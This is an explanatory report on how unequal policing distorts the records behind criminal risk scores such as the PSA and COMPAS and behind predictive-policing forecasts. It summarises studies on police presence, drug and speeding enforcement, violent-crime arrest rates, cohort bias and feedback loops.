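# Unequal policing and the limits of crime risk prediction

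## How do police records become risk scores?

A risk assessment instrument is a scoring rule that uses facts already on file to estimate a person's chance of some future event, such as a new arrest. Courts in most US states use these instruments, mainly before trial and at sentencing, and prison, probation and parole services use them too. Before trial, a judge sees the score when deciding what to do with someone jailed on a new charge. The judge can release the person, attach conditions such as supervision or drug testing, set money bail, or order detention, and usually has to weigh the risks of flight and new crime quickly and with little information. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2019 count by the Pretrial Justice Institute that over 60% of the US population lives where courts use these tools. In 2017, New Jersey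 almost eliminated cash bail and began requiring judges to consider a risk score, while leaving the decision to them.

Supporters of risk scores first point to how much judges differ. Brookings Institution's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes one unnamed jurisdiction where some judges released about half of defendants and others almost 90%. In a simulation, a checklist of two facts, age and past missed court dates, would have let those judges detain 30% fewer people with no rise in pretrial misconduct. That measure includes only recorded misconduct, as do nearly all such measures in this field.

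### From an offence to a record

Suppose a thirty-year-old man with no criminal record is carrying a small amount of an illegal drug. He has committed an offence, but nobody else knows. *The Progression of Disparities within the Criminal Justice System* (Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues, 2023) describes the justice system as a funnel with all crime at the top and prison sentences at the bottom. An offence enters the funnel when somebody reports it or police discover it. Drug possession has no victim to report it, so it enters mostly by discovery. An officer would have to stop and search this man, and the chance of that depends a good deal on where he spends his evenings and how many officers work there.

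Surveillance exposure here means how likely a person's conduct is to enter a police record, whatever that conduct is. When two groups differ in surveillance exposure, this report calls the one with higher exposure the more-policed group and the other the less-policed group. The labels do not describe how much either group offends.

For offences with a victim, household surveys can measure the first loss, which is crime that police never learn of. According to *Criminal Victimization, 2024*, a US Bureau of Justice Statistics bulletin (Tapp and Coen, 2025), 47.9% of violent victimizations and 30.5% of property victimizations came to police attention in 2024. The share was 75% for motor vehicle theft and 23.6% for rape and sexual assault. Some victims did not report because they feared reprisal, thought the police would not help, or thought the matter was too small. *Preliminary Victimization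 Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) does not give the share reported to police, but it shows how much the estimated total depends on the questionnaire. A redesigned version yields 8.2 million violent victimizations for 2024, compared with 6.7 million from the old one.

An officer who finds a drug on a man can arrest him, issue a fine or citation, or let him go with an informal warning, which normally leaves no record. Police also leave some incidents reported by the public out of their crime records.

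According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025. Police clear a crime when they arrest someone for it, or when they identify the offender but can't make an arrest for a reason outside their control. Multiplying the share of property crimes reported to police (0.305) by the share of those cleared (0.174) suggests that police identify an offender in about one property crime in twenty. This estimate is rough because the sources cover different years and the survey behind the reporting figure leaves out thefts from businesses.

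After an arrest, the authorities decide whether to charge and a court decides whether to convict, and some cases drop out at each point. Other entries don't reflect a new offence. Police can arrest the wrong person, and a charge stays on file as pending until the court reaches it. People already in the system can also acquire records that someone never arrested cannot, such as a missed court date or a past jail sentence. The Harris County, Texas, data that Zilka and colleagues used contain nothing from other jurisdictions, so a person's recorded history can be incomplete if they have moved across a county line.

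Each fact that makes it through this process into a score is called a recorded feature, or marker. Over-recording adds facts to the record that have little bearing on future offending, and under-recording leaves offences out.

### Two instruments

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a short point score whose full formula is public. Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) lists nine factors, eight of which come from the current case or from past ones; the ninth is age. Race is not among them. In most places, as Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research explains, staff look the factors up in local databases and software adds the points. The PSA produces a score for failure to appear in court, a score for new criminal arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for new violent arrest. These are the points for new criminal arrest:

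| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Another charge pending at the time of arrest | 3 |
| Aged 22 or younger at arrest | 2 |
| Earlier sentence to incarceration | 2 |
| Earlier violent convictions | 1 for one or two, 2 for three or more |
| Missed court dates in the past two years | 1 for one, 2 for two or more |
| Earlier misdemeanor conviction | 1 |
| Earlier felony conviction | 1 |

The total, from 0 to 13, converts to a scale from 1 to 6. Each jurisdiction then draws up its own table matching scores to release conditions.

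Suppose the officer did arrest the man with the drug, and police arrest him again for shoplifting a few weeks later, before his first case has been heard. His pending charge adds 3 points, which gives him a score of 3 out of 6. If the officer had let him off with a warning, the same conduct would have left him with 0 points and a score of 1. If a court had already convicted him of a misdemeanor for the drug, without a jail sentence, he would have 1 point and a score of 2. An untested accusation thus adds three times as many points as a misdemeanor conviction. The PSA's designers based the weights on how strongly each factor is associated with later arrest, not on whether guilt was proven. A single past event can also count more than once. One violent felony conviction with a prison sentence adds 4 points, one for the felony, one for the violence and two for the sentence.

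COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is longer and less open. Its maker, Northpointe (2011), described it as a tool for assessing both risk and needs, with separate models for general and violent recidivism. It combines historical facts with circumstances that can change, and has 116 items according to the Center for Court Innovation's *COMPAS Validation Study* (2016). Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) describes the failure-to-appear scale, which is based mostly on past missed court dates, current charges for failure to appear, earlier offending under supervision and general criminal involvement, but also includes unstable housing. Scores on that scale run from 1 to 10, and 8 or more is high.

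The company behind COMPAS has kept its formula a trade secret. Eric Loomis, whose judge had seen his COMPAS score at sentencing, challenged this secrecy before the Wisconsin Supreme Court in 2016 and lost. The court held that it was enough to be able to see the inputs and the resulting score. Researchers still know COMPAS well because of an analysis by the news organisation ProPublica. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016) compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what the records showed over the next two years. Defendants there answer the COMPAS questionnaire when they are booked into jail. The data from this analysis became the field's standard test case.

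Both instruments score people. Police departments also buy tools such as PredPol and HunchLab, which forecast where crime is most likely so that commanders can decide where to send patrols. These forecasts affect personal scores through police records. A patrol exposes everyone in its area to more surveillance, and the arrests it makes there later become markers in the scores of the people arrested.

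### How often is a flag right?

A score starts to sort people once somebody picks a threshold, the score at or above which the tool flags a person as high risk. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, used ProPublica's data on 4,743 people to work out how the COMPAS "high risk" flag for violence compared with later violent re-arrest. Scaled to 1,000 people and rounded to whole persons, the result looks like this:

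| | Re-arrested for violence | Not re-arrested for violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged high risk | 69 | 76 | 145 |
| Not flagged | 104 | 751 | 855 |
| Total | 173 | 827 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures of accuracy come from these cells. The percentages below are Pollanen's, from the unrounded data.

| Measure | Definition | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of everyone who go on to have the outcome | 173 of 1,000, or 17.3% |
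| Precision | Among people flagged, the share who go on to have the outcome | 69 of 145, or 47% |
| Recall | Among people who go on to have the outcome, the share flagged | 69 of 173, or 39.6% |
| False positive rate | Among people who do not have the outcome, the share flagged | 76 of 827, or 9.2% |
| Likelihood ratio | Recall divided by the false positive rate | 39.6 ÷ 9.2, or 4.3 |

Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the chance that a given flag is right, so it is the number a judge would most naturally want. Recall, also called sensitivity, is the share of violent cases that the tool flags. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of the flag itself. Here it is 4.3, meaning the tool is 4.3 times as likely to flag someone who will have the outcome as someone who will not.

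One formula ties these together, and it is easiest in odds, the chance for something divided by the chance against it. Write the base rate as π, recall as s and the false positive rate as q. The people flagged correctly make up a share π × s of everyone, and the people flagged wrongly a share (1 − π) × q. Dividing the first by the second gives

odds that a flag is right = π/(1 − π) × s/q = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio.

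The base-rate odds in the table are 173 to 827, or 0.209. Multiplying them by 4.3 gives 0.90, or about 90 right flags for every 100 wrong ones. Dividing 0.90 by 1.90 (one plus the odds) converts the odds back into a share, 0.47, which is the precision in the table.

Precision can therefore fall for two unrelated reasons. One is that the outcome is rarer. Pollanen puts violent re-arrest before trial at 2–5% in most jurisdictions, and at 3% a flag with the same likelihood ratio of 4.3 would be right only about 12% of the time. The other is that the flag is weaker because it is applied more often to people who will not have the outcome. Unequal records can make a flag less accurate for one group in this second way, even if both groups have the same base rate.

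Precision also depends on the threshold, the sample and the definition of the outcome, so an instrument's precision figure means little without them. Larson and colleagues reported that only 20% of COMPAS predictions of violent recidivism in the same county came true, less than half the figure from Pollanen's calculation.

### Distorted inputs and distorted outcomes

Unequal policing can damage the facts that go into a score, the outcome that developers check it against, or both.

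Feature distortion is a gap between recorded history and actual past conduct that differs between groups. The man with the drug scores 3 on the PSA, while a man with the same habits on a quieter street scores 1. If police search one group far more often, more of its members who will never be re-arrested for violence will have markers on their records, and more of them will cross the threshold. In the table of 1,000 people, the number of wrong flags for that group would rise above 76, while the number of right flags would not necessarily rise above 69.

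Label distortion is a gap between recorded outcomes and people's actual later conduct that differs between groups. The outcome label is the recorded event that a model is trained to predict, and it stands in for re-offending. For the PSA, it is a new arrest during pretrial release, including an arrest by citation or summons. (Brookings describes the PSA as predicting convictions, but the PSA's documentation defines the outcomes as arrests.) *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (2021) also uses re-arrest in its tests, for any offence and for violent crime. If the two men both go on carrying drugs and police search only one of them, the data will show one failure and one success.

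So the 47% in the table measures agreement with police records. Some of the 76 people with "wrong" flags may have committed violence that nobody reported, and some of the 69 may have been arrested for something they did not do. Developers can test these tools only on people who were released, because there is no outcome to check for people whom judges kept in jail.

The label's accuracy varies by offence. The Brookings Institution cites marijuana as the clear case. Estimates put use at roughly equal rates across racial groups, yet courts have convicted Black Americans of possession at higher rates, so a model trained on those convictions would rate them as higher risk with no difference in behaviour. Convictions for violent crime seem to follow the pattern of victimization much more closely. More than half of violent victimizations go unreported, which does not by itself distort the label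 but would if the police missed one group's offences more often than another's.

Distorted features and distorted labels need different remedies, and they also differ in whether testing can reveal them. If only the features are distorted, re-arrest is still a fair measure of the tool's performance, and testing will show if the tool works badly for the more-policed group. If the label is distorted, the test is distorted too. Zilka and colleagues point out that a tool can predict re-arrest accurately, and look unbiased, simply because it has absorbed one group's higher chance of arrest. If both are distorted, the tool may even look better than it is, since heavy policing in the past is a decent predictor of heavy policing next year.

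When flags turn out wrong more often for one group, Pollanen attributes the problem to the records rather than the model. Where people who will not offend have picked up more markers in their records, the best precision (the share of flags that prove correct) any model can reach is lower. Pollanen calls this limit the surveillance ceiling. Neither a new threshold nor a fairness constraint (a rule that some statistic, such as the flag rate, be equal across groups) can recover the lost signal. The proof covers only distorted features. It assumes the outcome is observed correctly, although the data Pollanen uses to illustrate it measure violence by re-arrest.

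## How much do differences in policing change the record?

Nobody can measure surveillance exposure from arrest records alone. If one group has three times as many arrests per person as another, its members may offend three times as often, or police may catch them three times as often for the same conduct. It could also be a mixture, such as 1.5 times the offending and twice the arrests per offence. To separate the two, researchers need a measure of conduct, or at least of police presence, that does not come from arrests, and they have found such measures for only a few offences.

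### Where officers spend their time

Few US police departments release data on where officers go during a shift. *Smartphone Data Reveal Neighborhood-Level Racial Disparities in Police Presence* (Chen, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) infers officers' movements from commercial location data on more than 50 million phones. It counts a phone as a patrol officer's if it appeared inside a police station on at least five days in a month and followed a patrol routine from home to the station, around the city, back to the station and home again. This method identified 9,833 officers in 21 large cities between February and November 2017. The number of phones identified in each city closely tracks the FBI's estimate of police force size (a correlation of 0.98), though the match per resident is looser (0.49).

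The researchers then added up the hours officers spent in each neighbourhood, defined as a census block group of roughly 1,000 people. Police spent 3.6% more time in a neighbourhood for every additional 10 percentage points in its share of Black residents, and 5.2% more for every additional 10 points in its share of Hispanic residents. Comparing only neighbourhoods within the same city raised the figure for Black residents to about 5.3%.

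Some of this extra time meets a need, since residents call the police and officers go where there is violence. Chen and colleagues therefore adjusted for population, income, education, nearby homicides and the share of households that returned their census forms (a stand-in for community ties). They chose homicides because heavier patrols affect the recording of killings less than that of other crimes. These adjustments removed about a third of the within-city gap for Black neighbourhoods and all of it for Asian ones. Police time was still about 3.4% higher for every 10-point increase in the Black share of residents. The estimate implies that police spend about 22% more time in a neighbourhood that is 80% Black than in one that is 20% Black, if both are in the same city and match on all these measures.

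The second neighbourhood may need that extra 22% if the adjustments don't fully capture its demand for police. Homicides are rare, and a neighbourhood with none may still have many robberies. The researchers' conclusions held when they used more years of homicide data and, for New York, residents' calls to the city's 311 service line, but they do not claim that the remaining gap is excessive policing. The gap also varies widely between cities. In Boston, police spent about as much time in the whitest neighbourhoods as in the Blackest. In Charlotte, the Blackest neighbourhoods got over 100 more hours of observed police time, but differences in income, education and similar factors explained almost all of the gap.

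Franchi, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting disparities in police deployments using dashcam data*, trained an image-recognition model to find police vehicles in 24.8 million pictures taken by cameras in rideshare cars in New York City in 2020. They estimated how often a police vehicle is in view on the streets where members of each racial group live. In residential zones, the figure was 1.08 times the city average for Black and Hispanic residents, 0.95 for white residents and 0.81 for Asian residents. They did not adjust for crime, because a model trained on arrests will reflect the difference in deployment whatever its cause.

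The most heavily patrolled neighbourhood in their data had almost 20 times the police presence of the least patrolled. But that neighbourhood, Gramercy in Manhattan, contains a major police training centre, and commercial zones had about twice the city average. A patrol car parked outside an office tower probably does little to raise a local resident's chance of a drug charge. Vehicle counts also leave out officers on foot and unmarked cars. Police presence measured this way is therefore only a rough guide to residents' exposure to surveillance.

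The differences in presence are also small next to the differences in arrests. According to FBI statistics that Chen and colleagues cite, police arrested Black people at twice the rate of white people in 2019. In six cities with public arrest locations, each 10-percentage-point increase in a neighbourhood's share of Black residents was associated with 21% more arrests and 13% more arrests per hour of police presence. After adjustment for neighbourhood conditions, presence accounted for 57% of the gap in arrests between more and less Black neighbourhoods, and arrests per hour accounted for the other 43%. Location data cannot show whether officers make more arrests per hour because they apply a stricter standard, because they spend their time differently, or because more crime happens in front of them.

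### Offences that police find for themselves

Some offences are recorded mainly because officers look for them. *Heterogeneous causal effects of neighborhood policing in New York City* (2020) puts 55 misdemeanour offences in this group because police activity uncovers them more often than victims' complaints do. The paper measures crime by murders, manslaughters, robberies and felony assaults rather than by recorded misdemeanours, which reflect enforcement priorities more than the true level of crime.

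Drug selling, like drug possession, comes to light mostly through police work. The sociologist Katherine Beckett estimated who sold drugs in Seattle and compared them with the people arrested for it. For *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle* (2004), she drew on household surveys, deaths, emergency-room visits and a survey at a needle exchange, and used drug users' accounts of selling and buying to estimate who the sellers were. Using the same approach, Beckett, Nyrop and Pfingst found in *Race, Drugs, and Policing* (2006) that Black people made up 64% of those arrested for delivering drugs, well above their share of sellers. Beckett's 2008 follow-up, also titled *Race and Drug Law Enforcement in Seattle*, reported that Black people were 8% of the city's population and 67% of those arrested for delivering a serious drug in 2005–2006, while most sellers were white.

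Those last two figures imply a minimum size for the gap. If most sellers were white, fewer than half were Black. Even if half had been Black, police would have made 67 arrests of Black sellers for every 33 arrests of other sellers, or about twice as many per seller. With any smaller Black share, the ratio is higher.

Beckett and her colleagues traced the disparity to the police's focus on crack cocaine, their priority for outdoor markets, and their concentration of officers in racially mixed areas. They concluded that neither crime rates nor community complaints explained these practices. The study's weak point is its estimate of who sells drugs. People who use a needle exchange inject their drugs, so their purchases may be a poor guide to the crack market. The surveys would have to be badly wrong to account for a twofold gap, but the study covers only one city, some twenty years ago.

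Researchers can measure speeding much better, because phones record it. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* (Cai, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) uses driving data from about 25 million trips by 270,000 drivers in ten US cities. For each police beat (the area a patrol covers), it calculates the share of driving time spent at least 15 km/h, or about 9 mph, over the limit. That share had almost no relation to the racial make-up of the beat (a correlation of 0.04). The paper then compares these shares with nearly 800,000 police stops for speeding.

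After adjusting for the amount of driving and speeding, they estimated that a beat where 75% of residents are not white has about 20% more speeding stops than one where 75% are white. This is an unweighted average over ten cities that differ greatly, and it is only just statistically significant at the usual threshold. Their estimates for individual cities imply that the less white of two such beats would have roughly three times as many stops in Mesa, Arizona, but about 45% fewer in Houston. In each of the ten cities, police made between 56% and 76% of speeding stops in areas with just 10% of residents. A department that picks a few roads for enforcement can therefore create a large racial gap in either direction, whatever its intentions.

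Cai and colleagues compared places, so they could not tell whether officers treat two drivers on the same road differently. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) compares individual drivers, using location data on 222,838 people who drove for the ride-hailing company Lyft in Florida. Minority drivers were 24 to 33% more likely to get a citation than white drivers travelling at the same speed. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Drivers of color more likely to be ticketed than white counterparts* (2025), the researchers found no discernible difference in speeding between the groups, and minority drivers paid fines up to about a third higher. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, cautions that the results may not apply to other drivers or states.

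Speed cameras offer another check because they ticket drivers without an officer deciding whom to stop. Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, used phone location data to estimate the racial mix of drivers on particular Chicago roads. Camera tickets matched that mix better than police stops did. UIC Today's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras* notes that cameras still ticketed Black drivers at slightly higher rates than their share of traffic, for reasons the researchers could not identify.

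A speeding ticket would not normally add points to a risk score, but the stop gives an officer the chance to check for warrants, smell marijuana or search the car, and any resulting charges can become markers. Police also stop drivers for broken tail lights and expired plates, and phone data don't measure how common those violations are. Cai and colleagues found more traffic stops of all kinds in less white areas in all ten cities, including Houston, but could not determine how much of the difference was due to more violations.

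### Offences that victims report

Because victims report robberies and assaults, patrols have less influence on whether the police learn of these crimes. Many researchers therefore treat re-arrest for violence as the fairest available test of a risk score.

*On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues, 2021) checked this against about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 US states recorded between 2007 and 2016. The study kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each listed as Black or white, and measured how often police made an arrest. The last column gives the average gap within states, which is smaller than the overall gap because Black and white offenders are spread differently across states.

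| Offence | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 points |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 points |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 points |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 points |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 points |

The racial gap in arrests for violent crime is the reverse of the gap for drugs in Seattle. White offenders were more likely to be arrested, and almost twice as likely for robbery. For murder and rape, the difference within states is small.

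Much of the gap comes from where offences happen. In Memphis, Tennessee, police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults, compared with 54% in and around Nashville. Within each city, they arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee incidents with a Black offender and 5% of those with a white offender, so its low arrest rate reduces the statewide rate for Black offenders. Detroit has a similar effect in Michigan, where police made an arrest in 20% of simple assaults in the city and 43% in the rest of the state.

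Some of the gap remained within individual police agencies, and Fogliato and colleagues tried to explain it with a statistical model that included the victim's age and sex, the presence of a weapon, the time of day and other details. The estimated effect of the offender's race was small for assault and larger for robbery, and its size and sometimes its direction changed with the mix of incidents in the data. When the victim was white, white offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, but this difference shrank or reversed when the victim was Black. They concluded that no single estimate of the effect of race on arrest can be trusted, including those in earlier studies that used similar models.

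Fogliato and colleagues suggest two reasons why police make fewer arrests per violent crime in places where more offenders are Black. Departments may put less effort into cases with Black victims, and residents with good reason to distrust police may be less willing to help identify suspects. Differences in how agencies log incidents could also account for some of the gap. The study's data can't separate these explanations, but they do help reconcile this finding with the one on patrols. Agencies with a larger share of Black offenders had more officers per resident but no more per violent incident, so a neighbourhood can see a lot of police and still have most of its robberies go unsolved.

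The data cover only incidents that police knew about and recorded. Some departments may record fewer of the cases they fail to solve, which would make their arrest rates look too high. The data also count most Hispanic people as white. The arrest rates are per incident, so they do not show how many different people escaped arrest.

### Which records track conduct better?

Arrest records match actual offending most closely for murder. Police learn of most killings and make an arrest in about seven in ten of the recorded cases above, at similar rates for Black and white offenders within a state. The racial gap in arrests is equally small for rape, but arrest records miss most rapes because most victims never go to the police and only about a quarter of known cases lead to arrest. A model trained on re-arrest will therefore tend to underestimate the risk from sex offenders of any race.

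Robbery and assault fall in between. Someone who commits four simple assaults that police know about would be arrested, on average, once in Memphis and twice in Nashville. Fogliato and colleagues point out that the person in Memphis would have a shorter recorded history and would also be less likely to be counted as reoffending when developers check a risk model's predictions. A developer who pools data from both cities would tend to underestimate how many people in Memphis go on to commit violence.

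For drug, traffic and public order offences, the record depends most on where officers look and whom they stop. Sending patrols where past arrests were highest can make this distortion worse over time. An instrument that combines these offences with violent ones is affected by both uneven policing and unsolved violent crimes. The Public Safety Assessment gives a pending charge the same weight whether it is for drug possession or robbery. In a heavily patrolled neighbourhood where few robberies are solved, a man who only ever carried drugs may have a longer record than a man who committed two robberies. The two errors do not cancel out, because they affect different people.

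This also matters when choosing an outcome label. Using violent re-arrest instead of any re-arrest removes most of the offences whose detection depends on patrols. But violent re-arrest misses a large share of violence, and a larger share in some cities than in others. The racial gap in this label may run in the opposite direction from the gap in the features.

It is much less clear how much of this reaches the scores. *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, a review by Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), found extensive research on racial differences in how well arrests measure crime, but little that measures the resulting bias in algorithms. Zilka and colleagues are among the few who have tried to measure it, by estimating the offences that never entered the record.

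### When policing changes between generations

Policing differs over time as well as between places, and researchers have directly measured how changes over time affect predictions. Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023), in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, followed 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago. They trained models on an older group, born between 1979 and 1988, to predict who would be arrested between the ages of 17 and 24, then applied the same models to a younger group born in the mid-1990s.

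One model used six well-known risk factors: sex, race, self-control, family poverty, and the marital status and immigrant generation of the person's caregiver. Another started from 35 facts about the person, family and neighbourhood. The researchers had built both models on data from the older group, so both fitted that group almost perfectly, but they predicted far too many arrests for the younger group.

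The researchers measured the error with a calibration slope, which compares actual arrests with predicted ones. A slope of 1 means that 40% of the people given a 40% chance of arrest are arrested. The six-factor model had a slope of 0.53 for the younger group, so only about 21% of the people given a 40% chance were arrested. Its predictions were therefore 89% too high (1/0.53 = 1.89). The larger model had a slope of 0.64, and its predictions were 56% too high.

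Real risk instruments rely mostly on criminal history, so the researchers added whether someone had been arrested at 17 or 18 and predicted arrest between ages 19 and 24. The slopes improved to 0.60 and 0.74, but predictions were still about 67% and 35% too high. The error appeared within each of the three racial groupings they studied.

The over-prediction is only partly due to police making fewer arrests for the same conduct. Sampson, who co-wrote the study, reported in Vital City in 2026 that drug arrests in Chicago fell by 90% between 1995 and 2020, and arrests for disorder by nearly 100%. Surely some of that drop came from changes in enforcement, since disorderly conduct did not vanish. But the over-prediction was almost the same when the researchers left out drug arrests. An earlier analysis of the data found that changes in behaviour and changes in enforcement contributed about equally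 to the gap in arrests between the generations. Only the enforcement part is label distortion, because the rest is a real fall in offending, which a model trained on older data would also fail to predict.

The same shift makes old markers hard to compare with new ones. Someone who carried drugs in Chicago in the mid-1990s was probably far more likely to be arrested for it than someone who did the same in 2020. A 45-year-old and a 25-year-old with identical past conduct can therefore have quite different arrest records when they come to court, even if they are the same race and from the same street.

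Scaling down every score would not fix the problem, because the models also ranked people differently depending on which generation they learned from. On average, only 53% of the younger people placed in the top quarter for risk by models trained on the older group were also placed there by models trained on the younger group. Some risk factors were related to arrest differently in the two groups. For example, having a caregiver who was a first-generation immigrant was associated with a lower chance of arrest in the older group and a higher one in the younger.

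Montana and colleagues studied a cross-section of one city's children, not defendants, and most of their risk factors were family circumstances instead of court records. They recommend repeating the work on people already in the justice system. They also warn that arrest rates, which had been falling, have since levelled off or risen in many cases, so an old model could now err in the other direction. Agencies are often slow to update their tools. New York City's pretrial agency developed a tool in 2003 to predict who would miss court, and used it without an update until 2020.

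## Does acting on predictions make the data more unequal?

In Chicago, policing changed while the models stayed the same, but a forecast can also change policing. A program such as PredPol ranks small areas by predicted crime, and police patrol the highest-ranked ones. Officers there record offences that would otherwise have been missed. The program then retrains on data that includes those offences and ranks the same areas high again, and police return to them.

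Any link in this loop can fail. Officers may ignore the forecast. If patrols deter crime, they may reduce the number of records instead of adding to it. If the program trains only on burglaries that victims report, drug arrests made by patrols don't enter its data. Most of the dispute about feedback loops is over how often these links hold in practice.

A feedback loop between predictions and policing would also affect personal risk scores, because arrests supply both the scores' features and their outcome labels. Pollanen's surveillance ceiling, by contrast, is based on a fixed gap in records.

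### An urn with two neighbourhoods

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models the loop as random draws from an urn. One officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball at random and patrols the matching neighbourhood. The ball then goes back in the urn, along with another of the same colour if the officer saw a crime. Nobody records crime in the other neighbourhood that day. The share of red balls is therefore both the forecast for A and the chance that A gets the patrol.

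Suppose the officer sees a crime on 10% of visits to each neighbourhood, and the urn starts with 60 red balls and 40 black ones because police used to watch A more closely. Over the next 1,000 days, the officer will visit A about 600 times and record about 60 crimes, and visit B about 400 times and record about 40. The new records split 60 to 40, just like the old ones, so nobody could tell from them that the two neighbourhoods have the same amount of crime.

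In the long run, the red share settles at a random value drawn from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting counts. With 60 red balls and 40 of the other colour, that value averages 60% and usually falls between 50% and 70%. With one ball of each colour, every value from 0 to 100% is equally likely. So when the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, the patrols settle at an arbitrary split rather than all ending up in one neighbourhood, and collecting more data does not correct the split.

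The patrols run away to one neighbourhood if crime differs even slightly. Suppose the officer sees a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. B should then get 52.4% of the patrols (11/21). But if the urn holds n_A red balls and n_B black ones, the chance that the next new ball is red is

(n_A × 0.10) / (n_A × 0.10 + n_B × 0.11).

n_A and n_B reflect where the officer has already been, so a fair estimate would leave them out. When they are included, each extra black ball sends the officer to B more often, and those visits add more black balls. Ensign and colleagues proved that the officer eventually spends all their time in B, whatever the starting counts.

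That proof is about the very long run. If the urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and keeps them all, the expected growth rates imply that B's share takes about 14,000 recorded crimes to reach 60%. Predictions shift faster when a program trains on recent records, because each new record counts for more. Ensign and colleagues therefore gave every ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day, and used estimates of drug use in Oakland, California, as the true crime rates. The two areas with the most past incidents had 609 and 379 on file, and an estimated 3.69 and 2.82 drug-use incidents a day. Based on those rates, the first should have received 56.7% of the patrols, but its share moved towards 100%. A randomly chosen area had only 7 incidents on file, though its estimated drug use was 2.36 incidents a day.

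### Discounting what patrols find

Ensign and colleagues proposed a simple correction that discards some records of the crimes patrols discover in each area, in proportion to how often police go there. Suppose police spend 90% of days in area A and 10% in area B, and see a crime on 10% of their days in either. In 1,000 days they record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. The correction drops 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B, which leaves 9 from each. Survey statisticians similarly give less weight to people who were more likely to be in the sample.

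In the simulations, this made the urn converge on the true crime ratio. It also worked when the researchers filtered the input to PredPol's published algorithm without changing the algorithm, although the forecasts stayed noisy.

The correction requires knowing which records came from patrols and how likely police were to be in the area. It also assumes an officer's chance of recording a crime on a visit matches the true crime rate. If stricter enforcement explains part of the gap in arrests per hour that Chen and colleagues measured, discounting for patrol time would leave that part in the data.

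Crimes that residents report do not depend on where the officer is, so they weaken the feedback loop. If reports and discoveries have equal weight in the 10% and 11% example, the formula in the paper gives B 53.6% of the patrols, close to the correct 52.4%. If the two neighbourhoods have equal crime, reports bring the split back to 50–50. The calculation assumes that residents of both neighbourhoods report crime at the same rate. In the researchers' simulations, PredPol's algorithm still seemed to produce a runaway feedback loop, even with many reported incidents.

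### The Oakland simulation

The Oakland data came from a 2016 study by the statistician Kristian Lum and the political scientist William Isaac, which did much to start this debate. Isaac (2018) describes in *Human in the Loop* how they compared police records of drug crime with an estimate of where drug users lived, which they made by applying a national survey of drug use to a synthetic population of the city. Drug use appeared to be spread across Oakland, mostly following population density, but police records were concentrated in West Oakland and Fruitvale, where most residents were non-white and had low incomes.

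Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's algorithm on the police records. Its formula comes from models of earthquake aftershocks:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ)).

Here λ(t) is the forecast for one small area at time t, μ is its long-term background rate, and tᵢ is the time of each past incident. Each incident raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ and ω, and this increase fades at rate ω. Police using this formula would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

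To test for feedback, they added a 20% chance that officers would discover extra crimes in the targeted areas each day. The algorithm then predicted much higher odds of crime in those areas, relative to the rest of the city, than it did without feedback. They assumed the 20% figure, so the simulation shows what would happen if patrols added records at that rate.

PredPol objected that it did not use drug offences or arrests. The two researchers, who both worked at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), replied in HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that their data were crime reports, including reports that led to no arrest. About 65% of the incidents involved possession. The researchers had chosen drug crime because health surveys offered an independent measure of it. They also argued that the feedback result did not depend on the accuracy of their map of drug users. That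 is true of the mechanism, but the twofold racial gap applies only to drug records. The news organisation The Markup (2021) also points out that the study did not use forecasts that PredPol had given to police.

### Using only victims' reports

Makers of forecasting software often say that training on victims' reports avoids this problem. *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested this claim with a simulation based on Bogotá, Colombia. The simulation used victimization and reporting rates for each of the city's 19 urban districts, taken from a 2014 survey of about 10,000 residents. Depending on the district, 5% to 18% of residents had been victims of a crime in the previous six months, and 13% to 33% of those victims had reported it.

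They generated six years of artificial crimes to match these rates and removed the unreported ones. They then trained a model similar to PredPol's on about four years of the data. Each day, the model picked the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest predicted crime, about 5.7% of the city. When it had all the crimes, including the unreported ones, it put about the right number of hot spots in each district.

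When the model used only reported crimes, it shifted hot spots towards districts where more victims call the police. Usaquén had the highest victimization rate in the survey (18%) and the lowest reporting rate (13%). The model predicted only 20.4% as many hot spots there as it should have. In Kennedy, where 28% of victims reported, it predicted 126.1% as many as it should have. On average, a square in another district, Rafael Uribe Uribe, needed 2.7 times as much true crime as a square in Kennedy for the model to select it as a hot spot.

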